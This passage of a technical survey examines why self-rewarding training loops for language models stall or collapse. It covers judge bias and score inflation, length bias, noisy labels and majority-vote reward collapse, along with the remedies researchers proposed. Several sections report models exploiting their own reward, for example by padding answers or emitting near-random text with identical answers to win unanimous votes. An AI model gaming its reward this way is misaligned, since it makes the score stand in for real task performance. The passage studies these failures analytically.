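On 170 pairs for which GPT-4 had a consistent preference, the judge without special training did not improve, agreeing with GPT-4 on 57% of pairs after one round and 53% after four. The trained judge stayed at about 57%. Both judges' scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the sampling error is almost four points.

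A second test resembles the loop more closely. Each judge picked the best and worst of seven answers, and GPT-4 checked whether it agreed.

| Rounds | Without judge training | With judge training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.2% | 60.1% |
| 2 | 54.9% | 61.6% |
| 3 | 61.1% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 64.4% | 64.5% |

Here the judge without special training improved most in the later rounds and had caught up with the trained judge by the end. The round-three model, which supplied the preferences for round four, was only about two points behind the trained judge. The stall in round four therefore probably didn't happen because the judge had stopped improving, although a weaker judge in the earlier rounds may have had delayed effects.

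Judge training also caused problems. In the first round, the meta-judge chose the grading with the higher score 63% of the time. In the second, it did so 98% of the time. When two gradings gave the same score, it chose the one shown first 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second. After two rounds of judge training, the average score for the same kind of answers had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The original Llama 3 wrote all these answers, so the rise came from changes in the judge, not from better writing.

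Scores so close to the maximum leave little room to tell good answers apart. The judge partly made up for this by giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions called for whole numbers. According to *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the preference for the first grading hindered further improvement in the third round. The judge's agreement with human rankings rose at first but didn't keep rising. Training the judge on its own judgements seems to delay saturation in the answers but introduce it in the judging.

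### Chosen and rejected answers that grow alike

Even a good judge provides little training signal if all the answers are similar. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran ordinary self-rewarding for four rounds on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They had GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected answers from every round, so that changes in the model's own judging couldn't affect the comparison. The gap between the two scores shrank to about a ninth of its original size, and the model's internal representations of the two answers became more alike.

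The gradient of the DPO loss shows why this matters. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen answer $y_c$, which is the direction in which the weights must move to make that answer more likely, and let $g_r$ be the same for the rejected answer $y_r$. The gradient of the loss is then

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=-\beta\,(1-\sigma(\hat r))\,\big[g_c-g_r\big],$$

where $\hat r$ measures how much more the model has come to favour $y_c$ over $y_r$ than the reference model does. At the start of each round the two models are identical, so $\hat r=0$ and the factor before the brackets is $\beta/2$ for every pair. The size of the update then depends on the bracket. If both answers open with the same 90 tokens, those tokens contribute equally to both terms and cancel.

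Wang's group proved a more general version of this. If $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the internal representations of the two answers, the length of the bracket is at most

$$C\,\|h_c-h_r\|,$$

with a constant $C$ that depends on the pair. As the representations converge, the gradient goes to zero, provided that $C$ doesn't grow in the meantime. This may overstate the practical effect, since common training algorithms rescale small gradients. Rescaling can't restore a correct preference, though. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of half a point. The judge then orders two answers correctly 92% of the time if their true quality differs by one point, but only 56% of the time if it differs by a ninth of a point.

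The proposed remedy keeps a gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers. To find worse rejected answers, the loop also generates answers with the model from before the first round and uses one of those if it scores lower than the current model's worst. A first DPO run on these pairs produces a temporary model. If this model's best answer scores higher than the current model's best, it becomes the chosen answer. The current model then trains on the improved pairs. Since each round needs two DPO runs, Wang, Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of their method with four of ordinary self-rewarding. Their method had a win rate of 29.44% on AlpacaEval 2, against 19.69% for ordinary self-rewarding. With length control, the rates were 27.94% and 19.92%.

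Most of the improvement came from the old rejected answers. Using them without the temporary model raised the win rate to 29.06% after four rounds, or 25.73% with length control. But even with these answers, the length-controlled gains shrank from 5.6 and 6.6 points in the first two rounds to 3.8 and 1.0 in the last two, so the growing similarity of the answers can't be the whole explanation.

### Noisy labels that harden

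When two answers are equally good, the loop still labels one as better, and DPO treats that label as certain. The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the model's preference for the chosen answer relative to the reference model. The loss keeps falling as $z$ grows, so training always pushes for a stronger preference. In the next round, the same model applies this preference to new answers, so what began as noise can become a consistent bias.

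*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a judge that needs no grading instructions. The judge's reward for an answer is $\log\pi_t(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)$, which measures how much more likely the answer has become since the start. Training that makes an answer more likely therefore also raises its reward.

The researchers sampled five answers per prompt and compared how successive models ranked them. In the ordinary loop, the models after the first and second rounds of preference training picked the same best and worst answers for only 12% of prompts. The figure was 3% one round earlier, and random picks would match 5% of the time. Much of the loop's training signal was therefore close to noise.

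CREAM turns this disagreement into a weaker label. It calculates a consistency rate $C$, which is 1 if successive models rank all answers alike and 0 if their rankings are reversed, and trains on

$$-C\log\sigma(z)-(1-C)\log\sigma(-z).$$

This loss has its minimum where $\sigma(z)=C$. With $C=0.73$, the preference stops growing at $z\approx1$, and with $C=0.5$ the model learns no preference from the pair. CREAM averages the rate over all prompts in a round, so it weakens every label equally, whether or not the pair is doubtful.

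Wang's group ran its longest experiment on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with five rounds of preference training that used prompts from the training sets of five question-answering tests. The table gives the model's average accuracy on the five tests and its accuracy on one of them, GSM8K.

| Rounds | Ordinary loop, average | Ordinary loop, GSM8K | CREAM, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 78.4% | 80.2% |
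| 1 | 81.0% | 78.0% | 81.7% |
| 2 | 80.7% | 77.5% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 79.3% | 75.8% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 75.6% | 64.2% | 83.1% |
| 5 | 68.6% | 59.3% | 82.7% |

The ordinary loop peaked after one round, then lost 0.3, 1.4, 3.8 and 7.0 points. CREAM peaked after three rounds and lost less than one point over the next two. This fits with noisy labels compounding, but weaker labels also slow training, which would delay a decline from any cause. A version with a fixed, hand-picked $C$ reached 81.3% after two rounds, compared with 83.4% for the version with the measured rate. The slowdown may therefore explain part of the benefit, but probably not all.

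A weak starting model makes the problem worse. With the older Llama 2, the ordinary loop's average accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.1% in two rounds, while an outside judge with access to the correct answers raised it to 59.4%. Wang, He and colleagues also tried a judge that follows grading instructions, and performance fell from the first round. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reported gains with a model of similar size, but on different tests. The losses occurred on questions with known answers. Yuan's model had also slipped on such questions while its conversational win rate doubled.

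### Length bias

The loop can easily exploit a preference for long answers. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* measured this preference in a loop called DICE, whose reward resembles CREAM's but compares the current model with the one from the previous round. In the first round, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones.

DICE subtracts a penalty $\alpha|y|$ from the reward, where $|y|$ is the answer's length in characters, and sets $\alpha$ so that chosen and rejected answers are about equally long on average. The researchers tested this on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model that started with a length-controlled win rate of 12.7%. After one round on its own preferences, the results were:

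| Length penalty | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 13.3% | 2,570 |
| Balanced | 19.3% | 18.9% | 2,109 |
| Twice as strong | 9.1% | 14.4% | 876 |

Without a length penalty, the length bias used up almost all of the possible gain in one round. When the penalty was too strong, the answers became short and often lost.

Gains shrink even after correcting for length. In DICE's main experiments, which also mixed in preference data from before the loop, Zephyr's length-controlled win rate rose by 6.3 points in the first round and 1.7 in the second. A Llama 3 model gained 6.9 and then 2.5 points. The researchers report no continuous improvement beyond three iterations. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the loop without judge training also stalled in round four, although its answers had stayed the same length.

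The bias toward longer answers can also occur with an outside judge. Wang, Wang and colleagues repeated ordinary self-rewarding with a fixed outside judge that had 13 billion parameters. After four rounds, the raw win rate was 28.9%, compared with 19.7% for self-judgement. With length control, the rates were almost equal, at 19.6% and 19.9%.

### What the convergence theorem covers

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu and colleagues offer a more optimistic account, based on a loop in which the reward is the answer's log-probability under the current model. They measure the model's lack of confidence by

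$$\kappa_t=\mathbb E_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the model's most likely answer. If that answer has a probability of 1% for every prompt, $\kappa_t$ is 100. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- The model can represent the exact solution of each round's training objective.
- The most likely answer has a probability of at least $c>0$, for every prompt and in every round.
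- Its log-probability is always at least $\gamma>0$ above that of the next most likely answer.
- The weight $\beta$ in the training loss is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of answer pairs per round.

After $T$ rounds, the share of prompts for which the model gives its most likely answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is then, with high probability, at most of order

$$\frac{u+v_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n},\qquad u=c^{-1/2},\qquad v_T=q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\kappa_0},\qquad q=(1+\sqrt{nc})^{-1/2},$$

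leaving out logarithmic factors. More samples lower the whole bound, and more rounds lower only $v_T$, which contains the effect of the starting model. With $n=10{,}000$ and $c=0.01$, $v_T$ shrinks by a factor of 3.3 per round.

But the definition of $c$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$. Therefore $v_T$ is never larger than $u$, and going from one round to infinitely many can at most halve the bound. The assumptions about $c$ and $\gamma$ also cover every round, so they already include some of the stability that the theorem is supposed to explain.

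The bound is also uninformative for long answers. If the most likely answer has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about seven in ten billion. With 5,000 pairs per round, the bound is far above 100%, and the starting model's term would take about a thousand rounds to fall to 37% of its initial size. The result is more relevant to short answers, such as the final number in a maths problem.

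A model that follows grading instructions can give a low score to an answer it was very likely to write, which log-probability can't do by definition. This ability could let a model correct its mistakes. The theorem also leaves out ties, random variation between gradings, and the drift towards full marks. The length bias may even be reversed, because log-probabilities add up over tokens and longer answers usually score lower. Related certainty rewards in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) helped early on but later made answers much too short.

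Fu and colleagues note that published results improve quickly and then level off, which is consistent with exponential decay. But the curve would look the same if the loop ran out of distinguishable answers or if its labels had become noise.

### Saturation or the start of a decline

Four rounds are usually too few to tell whether a loop has levelled off or is about to get worse. Wang, Wang and colleagues ran ordinary self-rewarding on five models, with these length-controlled win rates:

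| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 3.0% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 8.7% | 13.3% | 17.0% | 17.5% | 19.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 20.0% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 33.1% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 11.5% | 19.8% | 21.7% | 20.2% | 21.5% |
| Mistral, 7B | 12.7% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 26.2% | 25.5% |

The two larger Llama models seemed to have stopped improving after three rounds, but both gained more than two points in the fourth. Mistral made its largest gain in round three. Qwen's win rate hardly changed after round one, and it could have stayed flat or started to fall in a fifth round. Most of the later changes are no larger than one or two sampling errors.

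In CREAM's five-round experiment, the ordinary loop also looked like saturation at first. After two rounds, its average accuracy was still slightly above the starting level and had dropped only 0.3 points in the latest round. The decline became clear in round four. That loop used log-probability ratios as its reward, so the timing may not carry over to judges that follow grading instructions. The decline came sooner in *TPMM-DPO* (2026), where a standard iterative DPO loop reached a length-controlled win rate of 28.7% against GPT-4.1-nano in its second round and fell to 23.4% in its third. With an average of earlier models as the reference, the third round reached 31.6%.

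A flat curve can also mean the loop has run out of useful comparisons before the model has reached its limit. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this for reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards. Once all the model's answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, that problem no longer contributes to training. The reward then levels off as it would if the model had nothing left to learn, but the remedy is to change the reward rather than stop training.

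Changing one part of the loop can help show whether gains are shrinking because the model is near its limit or because the loop is holding it back. In the ordinary loop, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gained only half a point in the third round, ending with a length-controlled win rate of 17.5%. When Wang's group brought back old rejected answers, the model reached 24.8% after three rounds, so it had still been far from its limit in the ordinary loop.

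## Why rewards from a model's own confidence rise and then fail

When problems have short final answers, a model can score its answers by taking a vote among them or measuring its confidence in them, without writing any grades. This takes little enough compute to repeat before every update, so researchers have run these loops for hundreds of rounds instead of four or five. In most of the long runs, accuracy rose and then fell.

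### How a majority vote becomes a reward

In majority voting, solutions that end in the most common final answer get a reward of 1, and all others get 0. After each update, the model's new answers determine the majority for the next batch of problems.

With these rewards, fully optimizing the standard objective against one vote multiplies the odds of the leading answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether that answer is right or wrong. A real update raises the odds by less. If each update doubles them, an answer with a 40% share starts with odds of 2 to 3. Three updates raise the odds to 16 to 3, a share of 84%, and ten updates raise the share to over 99%.

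He and colleagues tracked this process on four problems, training on one problem at a time with 1,024 answers per vote. On one problem, the same answer led throughout, and its share rose from 13% at the first step to 39% at step 10, 91% at step 20 and 99.8% at step 50. With only eight answers per vote, a close runner-up can win some early votes by chance, so the original leader doesn't always win in the end.

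This process explains why accuracy rises, but not why it falls. On its own, it would make accuracy level off at the share of problems where the leading answer is right, as sharpening does in general. Yet some long runs end with lower accuracy than they started with.

### Rewards from confidence and entropy

Voting works only if a program can compare final answers. Confidence rewards don't require comparable answers, because they use the probabilities the model assigns to its own text. In the table, $n$ is the number of tokens in answer $y$, $\pi_t$ is the model's distribution for the token at position $t$, $H$ is entropy, and $U$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

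| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Probability | $\pi(y\mid x)$ |
| Trajectory-level entropy | $\frac1n\log\pi(y\mid x)$ |
| Token-level entropy | $-\frac1n\sum_t H(\pi_t)$ |
| Self-certainty | $\frac1n\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\Vert\,\pi_t)$ |

All four rewards are high when the model predicts the next token with high confidence, but answer length affects them differently. If every token has a probability of 90%, a 10-token answer has a probability of 35% and a 100-token answer about 0.003%. The probability reward therefore strongly favours short answers.

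Averaging the log-probability over tokens removes this preference but favors answers padded with predictable text. Ten tokens with a probability of 50% each have an average log-probability of −0.69. If the model adds 90 tokens with a probability of 99% each, for example by repeating a phrase, the average rises to −0.08, so the model gets a much higher reward for an answer that contains nothing new.

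### Early parity with true answers

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, separately on a large set of competition problems called DAPO, on 12,000 MATH problems, and on 919 older AIME problems. With each set, training with majority voting roughly doubled the model's original accuracy on newer competition problems at its peak. When the model trained on MATH or AIME, this peak essentially matched the peak from training with true answers.

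On DAPO, the model at first did as well as it did when trained with true answers, but its accuracy peaked at 400 to 600 steps and then declined. The peak was about 75% of the final accuracy reached with true answers. At 16 problems per step, the model had seen only 6,400 to 9,600 problems by the peak. The decline therefore began before it had finished one pass through the set, so repeating the same problems too often can't be the cause. On MATH, the model completed two passes, or about 1,500 steps, before it collapsed.

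The collapse on DAPO was abrupt. The reward and the divergence from the original model both jumped just as test accuracy fell. Afterwards, the model wrote an almost random string of tokens followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. This earns the highest possible reward because all 32 answers to each problem agree. The vote compares answers to one problem at a time, so it can't detect repetition across problems.

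### Five rewards and their failures

To compare rewards directly, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on about 17,000 DAPO problems. They tuned the settings for each reward separately. Each step used 64 problems with eight answers each, so one pass through the data took about 270 steps.

| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow decline, no collapse within one pass |
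| Self-certainty | Slow decline, no collapse within one pass |
| Probability | Answers became much too short |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Answers filled up with repeated text |
| Token-level entropy | Answers filled up with repeated text |

These failures follow from the formulas. He et al. suggest that averaging the log-probability over the answer's length would probably fix the probability reward. But that average is the trajectory-level entropy reward, so the change could replace short answers with repetitive ones.

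The settings strongly affected how long majority voting lasted. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 answers per vote and within 220 steps with 16, but lasted the full pass with eight. Splitting each batch into single-problem updates led to collapse within 20 steps, because the model kept training on rewards from an earlier version's votes. A small KL penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. The collapse mentioned earlier, at about 1,000 steps under the most stable settings, came after roughly four passes.

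### Training on one problem at a time

He's group also trained the model separately on each of 25 MATH problems for 100 passes, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. When the model always picked the likeliest token, training changed two answers from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22 problems, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

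The result depended on whether the most confident of the eight sampled answers was usually right. It was usually right on the two problems that improved, even though the model's default answer was wrong. Self-reward can therefore correct an answer, but only if the model already tends to be more confident in correct answers.

Training on wrong answers can even help with other problems. The group trained the model on six problems, one at a time, where its most confident answers were mostly wrong. The model's answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. But these were the same two problems that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so they were favourable test cases.

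### Why the number of problems matters

In another experiment, He's group trained with majority voting on subsets of DAPO containing 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and failed with 512 or more. The difference between the smallest sets and the set of 512 held in three repetitions with different random seeds.

Training can remain stable even when the labels are wrong. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems for which its most common answer was wrong and made up over 40% of its answers. After 100 steps, all the labels were wrong, but accuracy on two competition tests had improved. Some of the early gains must therefore come from something other than correct labels. He et al. cite other researchers' explanation that early training teaches the model the right output format.

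The paper's hypothesis about set size is that training on a small set leads the model to memorise a few answers, while training on a large one changes its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. The larger divergence with more problems fits the hypothesis, but a factor of two is small given how much the outcomes differed.

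Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more specific explanation, based on a mathematical model of many problems that share parameters. It starts with a single problem that has two possible answers, plus and minus. The probability of plus is $p$, and its logit is $z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The learner samples three answers and rewards those in the majority. A plus gets a reward unless both other answers are minus, so its chance is $1-(1-p)^2$. For a minus the chance is $1-p^2$. The difference between the two is $2p-1$, and the average push on the logit is

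$$F(z)=p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

The push is zero at $p=0.5$, points towards the leading answer everywhere else, and fades as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. On a single problem, the model therefore drifts towards its leading answer and then stops changing, as in the sharpening described above.

Now take $N$ problems and let the logit of problem $i$ be

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v.$$

Here $u_i$ affects only problem $i$, while $v$ is a shared direction that moves all the answers the same way. In a language model, it could be a preference for short answers or for a particular number. The coupling $\lambda$ is the strength of its effect. With learning rate $\eta$, the average change per update is

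$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\,\overline F,$$

where $\overline F$ is the average push over all problems. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows, because training returns to each problem less often. The second doesn't, because every problem in every batch pushes on $v$.

If half of the problems lean towards plus and half towards minus, all with logits of size $a$, their pushes on $v$ cancel. If all the logits then shift towards plus by a small amount $w$, the average push becomes about $F'(a)\,w$. The shift therefore grows while the slope $F'(a)$ is positive, which is true for $a<\ln(2+\sqrt3)\approx1.32$, when the leading answer has a share below 79%. Once the problems are more decided than that, they dampen the common bias instead of amplifying it.

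Collapse depends on how much the bias can grow before the problems are decided. The logit $a$ rises at the rate $\eta F(a)/N$, and the logarithm of the shift at the rate $\eta\lambda^2F'(a)$. Dividing the second rate by the first and integrating up to 1.32 gives a total growth of

$$\Lambda=\lambda^2N\ln\frac{F^\star}{F(a)},\qquad F^\star=F(1.32)\approx0.096,$$

where $a$ is now the starting logit. A bias of initial size $\delta$ grows to $\delta e^{\Lambda}$. Once this is about 1, it can flip the problems that lean the other way. The critical number of problems is therefore

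$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\ln\big(F^\star/F(a)\big)}.$$

For example, take a coupling of 0.3, a seed $\delta$ of 0.01 and a starting logit of 0.5, so that each leading answer has a share of 62%. Then $F(0.5)\approx0.058$, the logarithm in the denominator is about 0.514, and

$$N_c\approx\frac{4.61}{0.09\times0.514}\approx100.$$

Before the problems are decided, the bias grows only tenfold, to 0.1, with 50 problems, but a hundredfold, to 1, with 100. Halving the coupling quadruples the critical number. Confidence has an even larger effect. If the leading answers start with a share of 77% instead of 62%, the critical number rises to about 7,000. Above 79%, collapse never happens in this model, however many problems there are.

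### Simulation, small network and language models

Ding tested the formula in simulations with real sampling and voting. Collapse became likely within a narrow range of problem counts, and accuracy then fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance for two answers. The formula predicts the trends correctly but not the exact thresholds. At a coupling of 0.28, for example, the simulated threshold was about 60 problems, but the formula gives 114 with a seed of 0.01. With Adam, a common optimiser for language models, the threshold was about nine times higher than with plain gradient descent. Models that started above the 79% limit never changed an answer, even when most of them were trained ten times longer.

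The second test used a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. The network received six digits and predicted whether the first three had the larger sum. Ding briefly trained it with true answers, then switched to majority voting and ran 924 experiments. The unmodified network collapsed more often as the number of problems grew.

To test the cause, Ding built a version of the network without the shared direction. It processed each input in both orders and subtracted one result from the other, which cancelled any bias common to all inputs. This version collapsed in none of 168 runs. When he added a strong shared bias back, it collapsed in 335 of 336 runs. This is good evidence that the shared direction caused the collapse in this network.

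Predicting collapse in advance worked less well. Simulations based on measurements of the initial network correctly predicted whether training would collapse in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. The simulations did rank runs well by their risk of collapse. But the theory predicted almost no growth of the bias for one confident network, which collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Such errors occur partly because the coupling between problems changes during training, while the formula treats it as fixed.

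| Claim | Toy simulation | Small Transformer | Pretrained language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| More problems make collapse likelier | Yes, with a sharp threshold | Yes, in the unmodified network | Yes, in the 1.7-billion-parameter model of He and colleagues |
| A shared direction causes the collapse | Yes | Yes | Plausible but untested |
| A formula gives the critical number in advance | Roughly | No | Untested |
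| A confident start prevents collapse | Yes | Not reliably | Untested |

Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the couplings and seeds in the formula were not measured on one. The identical answers in the experiment by Shafayat and colleagues look like the outcome he predicts. But their model began to decline during its first pass through the data, when it had seen each problem at most once. The total number of problems can't yet have affected the training by then, so the critical number can't explain that decline, though a shared bias could.

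To prevent the answers from becoming identical, Ding added a bonus in the same paper for keeping plus and minus equally common across problems. In the simulations, a strong enough bonus prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. In the Transformer, it kept the answers balanced, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on an arbitrary rule unrelated to the task. A language model could therefore fail in a similar way while still giving varied answers.

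### The Model Collapse Step

The time to collapse also depends on the model. In the experiments by He and colleagues, the base model Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from worked solutions, stayed stable throughout its run. Larger models failed sooner than smaller ones in the two model families where the group compared sizes.

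To measure this variation, He's group defined the Model Collapse Step as the training step at which reward accuracy under majority voting falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of sampled answers that get the same reward from the vote as from the true answer. If all eight answers to every problem agree on a wrong result, the vote gives each a reward of 1 when the true reward is 0, so reward accuracy is zero.

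Training a model on its own confidence until it collapses can help predict how much it would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers. Among seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more on AIME 2024. The time of collapse predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, the seven models failed after 14 to 195 steps. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven with true answers.

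The correlation rests on only seven models, and their results form two clusters, one at 14 to 22 steps and the other at 112 to 195, so it may mostly reflect a difference between two groups of models. The measure also requires true answers under the researchers' definition of reward accuracy, although they describe it as needing none. A developer without true answers would need a substitute, such as the point at which nearly all votes become unanimous.

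### Is collapse inevitable?

He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable with rewards of this kind, and that better settings only postpone it. Their tuning experiments support this for large problem sets, but several of their results are exceptions. Training on small sets stayed stable for 600 steps. Self-certainty didn't collapse regardless of how many answers were sampled, although it also brought little improvement.

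The weak effect of the KL penalty is also less conclusive than it looks, because the group used a small coefficient, $\beta=0.005$. Under the formula for a single vote, with the original model as the reference, this puts practically no limit on the odds of the leading answer, which can grow by a factor of $e^{200}$. Capping the increase at tenfold would require a $\beta$ of about 0.43. Such a strong penalty would also limit the gains, but its effect on collapse can't be inferred from one almost ninety times weaker.

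The simplest remedy is early stopping. Shafayat and colleagues recommend checking accuracy on a small set of problems with true answers and keeping the checkpoint that scores highest. This preserves the gains from the first 400 to 600 steps on DAPO, but it doesn't make a longer run possible. It also makes the loop depend on outside answers again.

Bai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *M-GRPO*, tried to stabilise the vote itself. They keep a second copy of the model that changes slowly. After each update, its weights become

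$$\theta_{\text{slow}}\leftarrow m\,\theta_{\text{slow}}+(1-m)\,\theta_{\text{current}},$$

with $m$ close to 1, for example 0.99. The slow copy writes a quarter of the answers in each vote. The method also discards answers with unusually low entropy compared with others to the same problem, to keep the model from becoming confident too early.

The group trained Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH without true answers and tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 held-out problems:

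| Model | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.5% |
| Majority voting, best checkpoint | 79.2% |
| Majority voting, end of training | 47.5% |
| M-GRPO with entropy filter, end of training | 79.75% |

M-GRPO's final performance was thus about equal to plain voting's peak, and reaching it didn't require searching for the best checkpoint. The text describes training as stable throughout but doesn't give the number of steps.

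With $m=0.99$, the original weights make up less than 1% of the slow copy after 500 updates, so the copy does not anchor the model to its starting point. It also has too few votes to outvote the current model when that model's answers all agree. The method therefore seems to slow the feedback without removing it, and the key question is whether it remains stable for several thousand steps.

Bai and colleagues also found that using more answers per vote delayed the collapse of plain voting, but He's group found that it made the collapse come sooner. The two groups used different models and problem sets, so it is unclear whether using more answers helps.

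Another approach is to let several models vote together. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) first measured the error of a self-generated reward as its average gap from the true reward. Suppose 60% of a model's answers agree on a wrong answer, 30% give the right one and 10% give another wrong one. A majority vote gives the wrong reward to the first two groups, which make up 90% of the answers, so the average error is 0.9. If each answer's reward is instead its share of the vote, the average error is 0.58. When the right answer leads with the same 60/30/10 split, the majority vote makes no errors and the share-based reward has an average error of 0.34.

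They then added artificial errors to true rewards while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic. For the same total error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. In their tests of self-reward, errors accumulated during training and shifted towards rewarding wrong answers.

Tan and colleagues' method, RLER, pools the answers of several models and blends the two kinds of reward, relying more on the majority vote when the group is confident and more on the shares when it is not. Each model trains on a different part of the problem set, which keeps the models from becoming too similar, and the researchers merge them into one at the end. They report a 6.2% improvement over the best other self-rewarding method and a result within 3.6% of training with true answers.

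They also report stable scaling as they add unlabelled problems. This is directly relevant to the failure with large problem sets, but it doesn't show how long training can continue. All the models learn from the pooled answers, so training can still reinforce a mistake they share.

*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on how long training can stay stable. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 DAPO problems. With plain majority voting as the reward, the model improved at first but collapsed after 50 steps. Their method stayed stable in a comparison of about 1,600 steps, well past the point where He's most stable run failed, although the models and settings differ.

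RESTRAIN weights every answer by how common it is, rather than counting only the most common one. If fewer than three of the 16 answers agree, it treats them all as wrong. It also gives less weight, fixed throughout training, to problems on which the original model was uncertain. Average accuracy over six tests rose from 38.0% to 51.0%, compared with 42.2% for plain voting and 51.4% for training with true answers. Without the answer weighting, training collapsed and accuracy ended at 37.5%.

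These results count against the claim that every self-rewarding loop must fail by about 1,000 steps, though they don't prove that one can run forever. Most of the evidence comes from small models. The largest that Shafayat, He, Bai, Yu and their colleagues trained had 8 billion parameters, so the collapse times and the success of the remedies may not carry over to much larger models.

### Self-checking on Countdown

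He and colleagues think this failure can be avoided in tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. They tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote an arithmetic expression and then, following a separate prompt, checked whether the expression used the right numbers and reached the target. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 puzzles. Both reached higher accuracy when the reward came from this self-check than when it came from trajectory-level entropy.

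The model's own verdict most likely served as the training reward, while the researchers used the true scoring function for measurement and for a comparison run with true rewards. The description leaves some doubt because it says that they used the true scoring function "for reward score computation", which could mean that a program decided the reward. But they call the model's verdict the proxy reward used during training, and they separately track how often it agreed with the true score. Agreement fell at around step 200, which couldn't have happened if the true score had been the reward.

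As training went on, agreement recovered and settled somewhat above 50%, and the true score kept rising. At that level of agreement, many verdicts could still be wrong. The wording of the checking prompt also mattered. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model improved with only one of two prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions improved with both, from just over 60% to more than 80%.

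He's group classes this as an external reward and argues that such rewards stay reliable as a model improves. That is true of a program that evaluates arithmetic, but the checker in this experiment was the model being trained, so its reliability could change with every update. The researchers give a step number only for the dip, at step 200, and describe no collapse afterwards. The experiment supports self-checking on easily checked puzzles, but it doesn't show that the checker would stay reliable over thousands of steps.

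## What a rising target score can hide

When the reward comes from an answer key or from running code, a loop can't reinforce a model's mistaken judgments of its own answers. But such a reward measures only whether each answer is right, not how many other problems the model could still solve with more tries or how well it does on unfamiliar ones. In their survey of self-improvement, Chen and colleagues attribute loss of diversity and other typical failures to weak evaluators. Several experiments with correct rewards have found such losses anyway, and in one the rewarded score itself collapsed.

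### Self-improvement reversal

*Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) introduced the term "self-improvement reversal" for cases where a loop raises pass@1 while other abilities decline. The researchers tested three loops on Llama 2, Mistral and Llama 3 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each loop started with supervised fine-tuning on existing solutions. The newest model then wrote 50 answers to every training problem, and the researchers checked them against the known answers. One loop fine-tuned the model on its correct answers, another used DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and the third alternated between the two.

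Pass@1 generally rose on common-sense questions, mathematics and programming. On GSM8K, Mistral went from 61.8% to 72.8% with the alternating loop. Scores levelled off or fell slightly after four or five iterations.

The group then gave the model from the first iteration up to 64 tries at each problem that Mistral had learned to solve, and it solved nearly all of them. This means little for the common-sense questions, because they have five options and 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. The mathematics result is better evidence that the loop had mainly made rare correct answers common. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found the same for 29 GSM8K problems that a model solved only after reinforcement learning. The original model solved all 29 within 64 tries, and 23.5% of its single tries were correct.

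Both correct and incorrect answers became less diverse in all three loops. They shared more word sequences, became more similar in meaning and contained fewer distinct equations.

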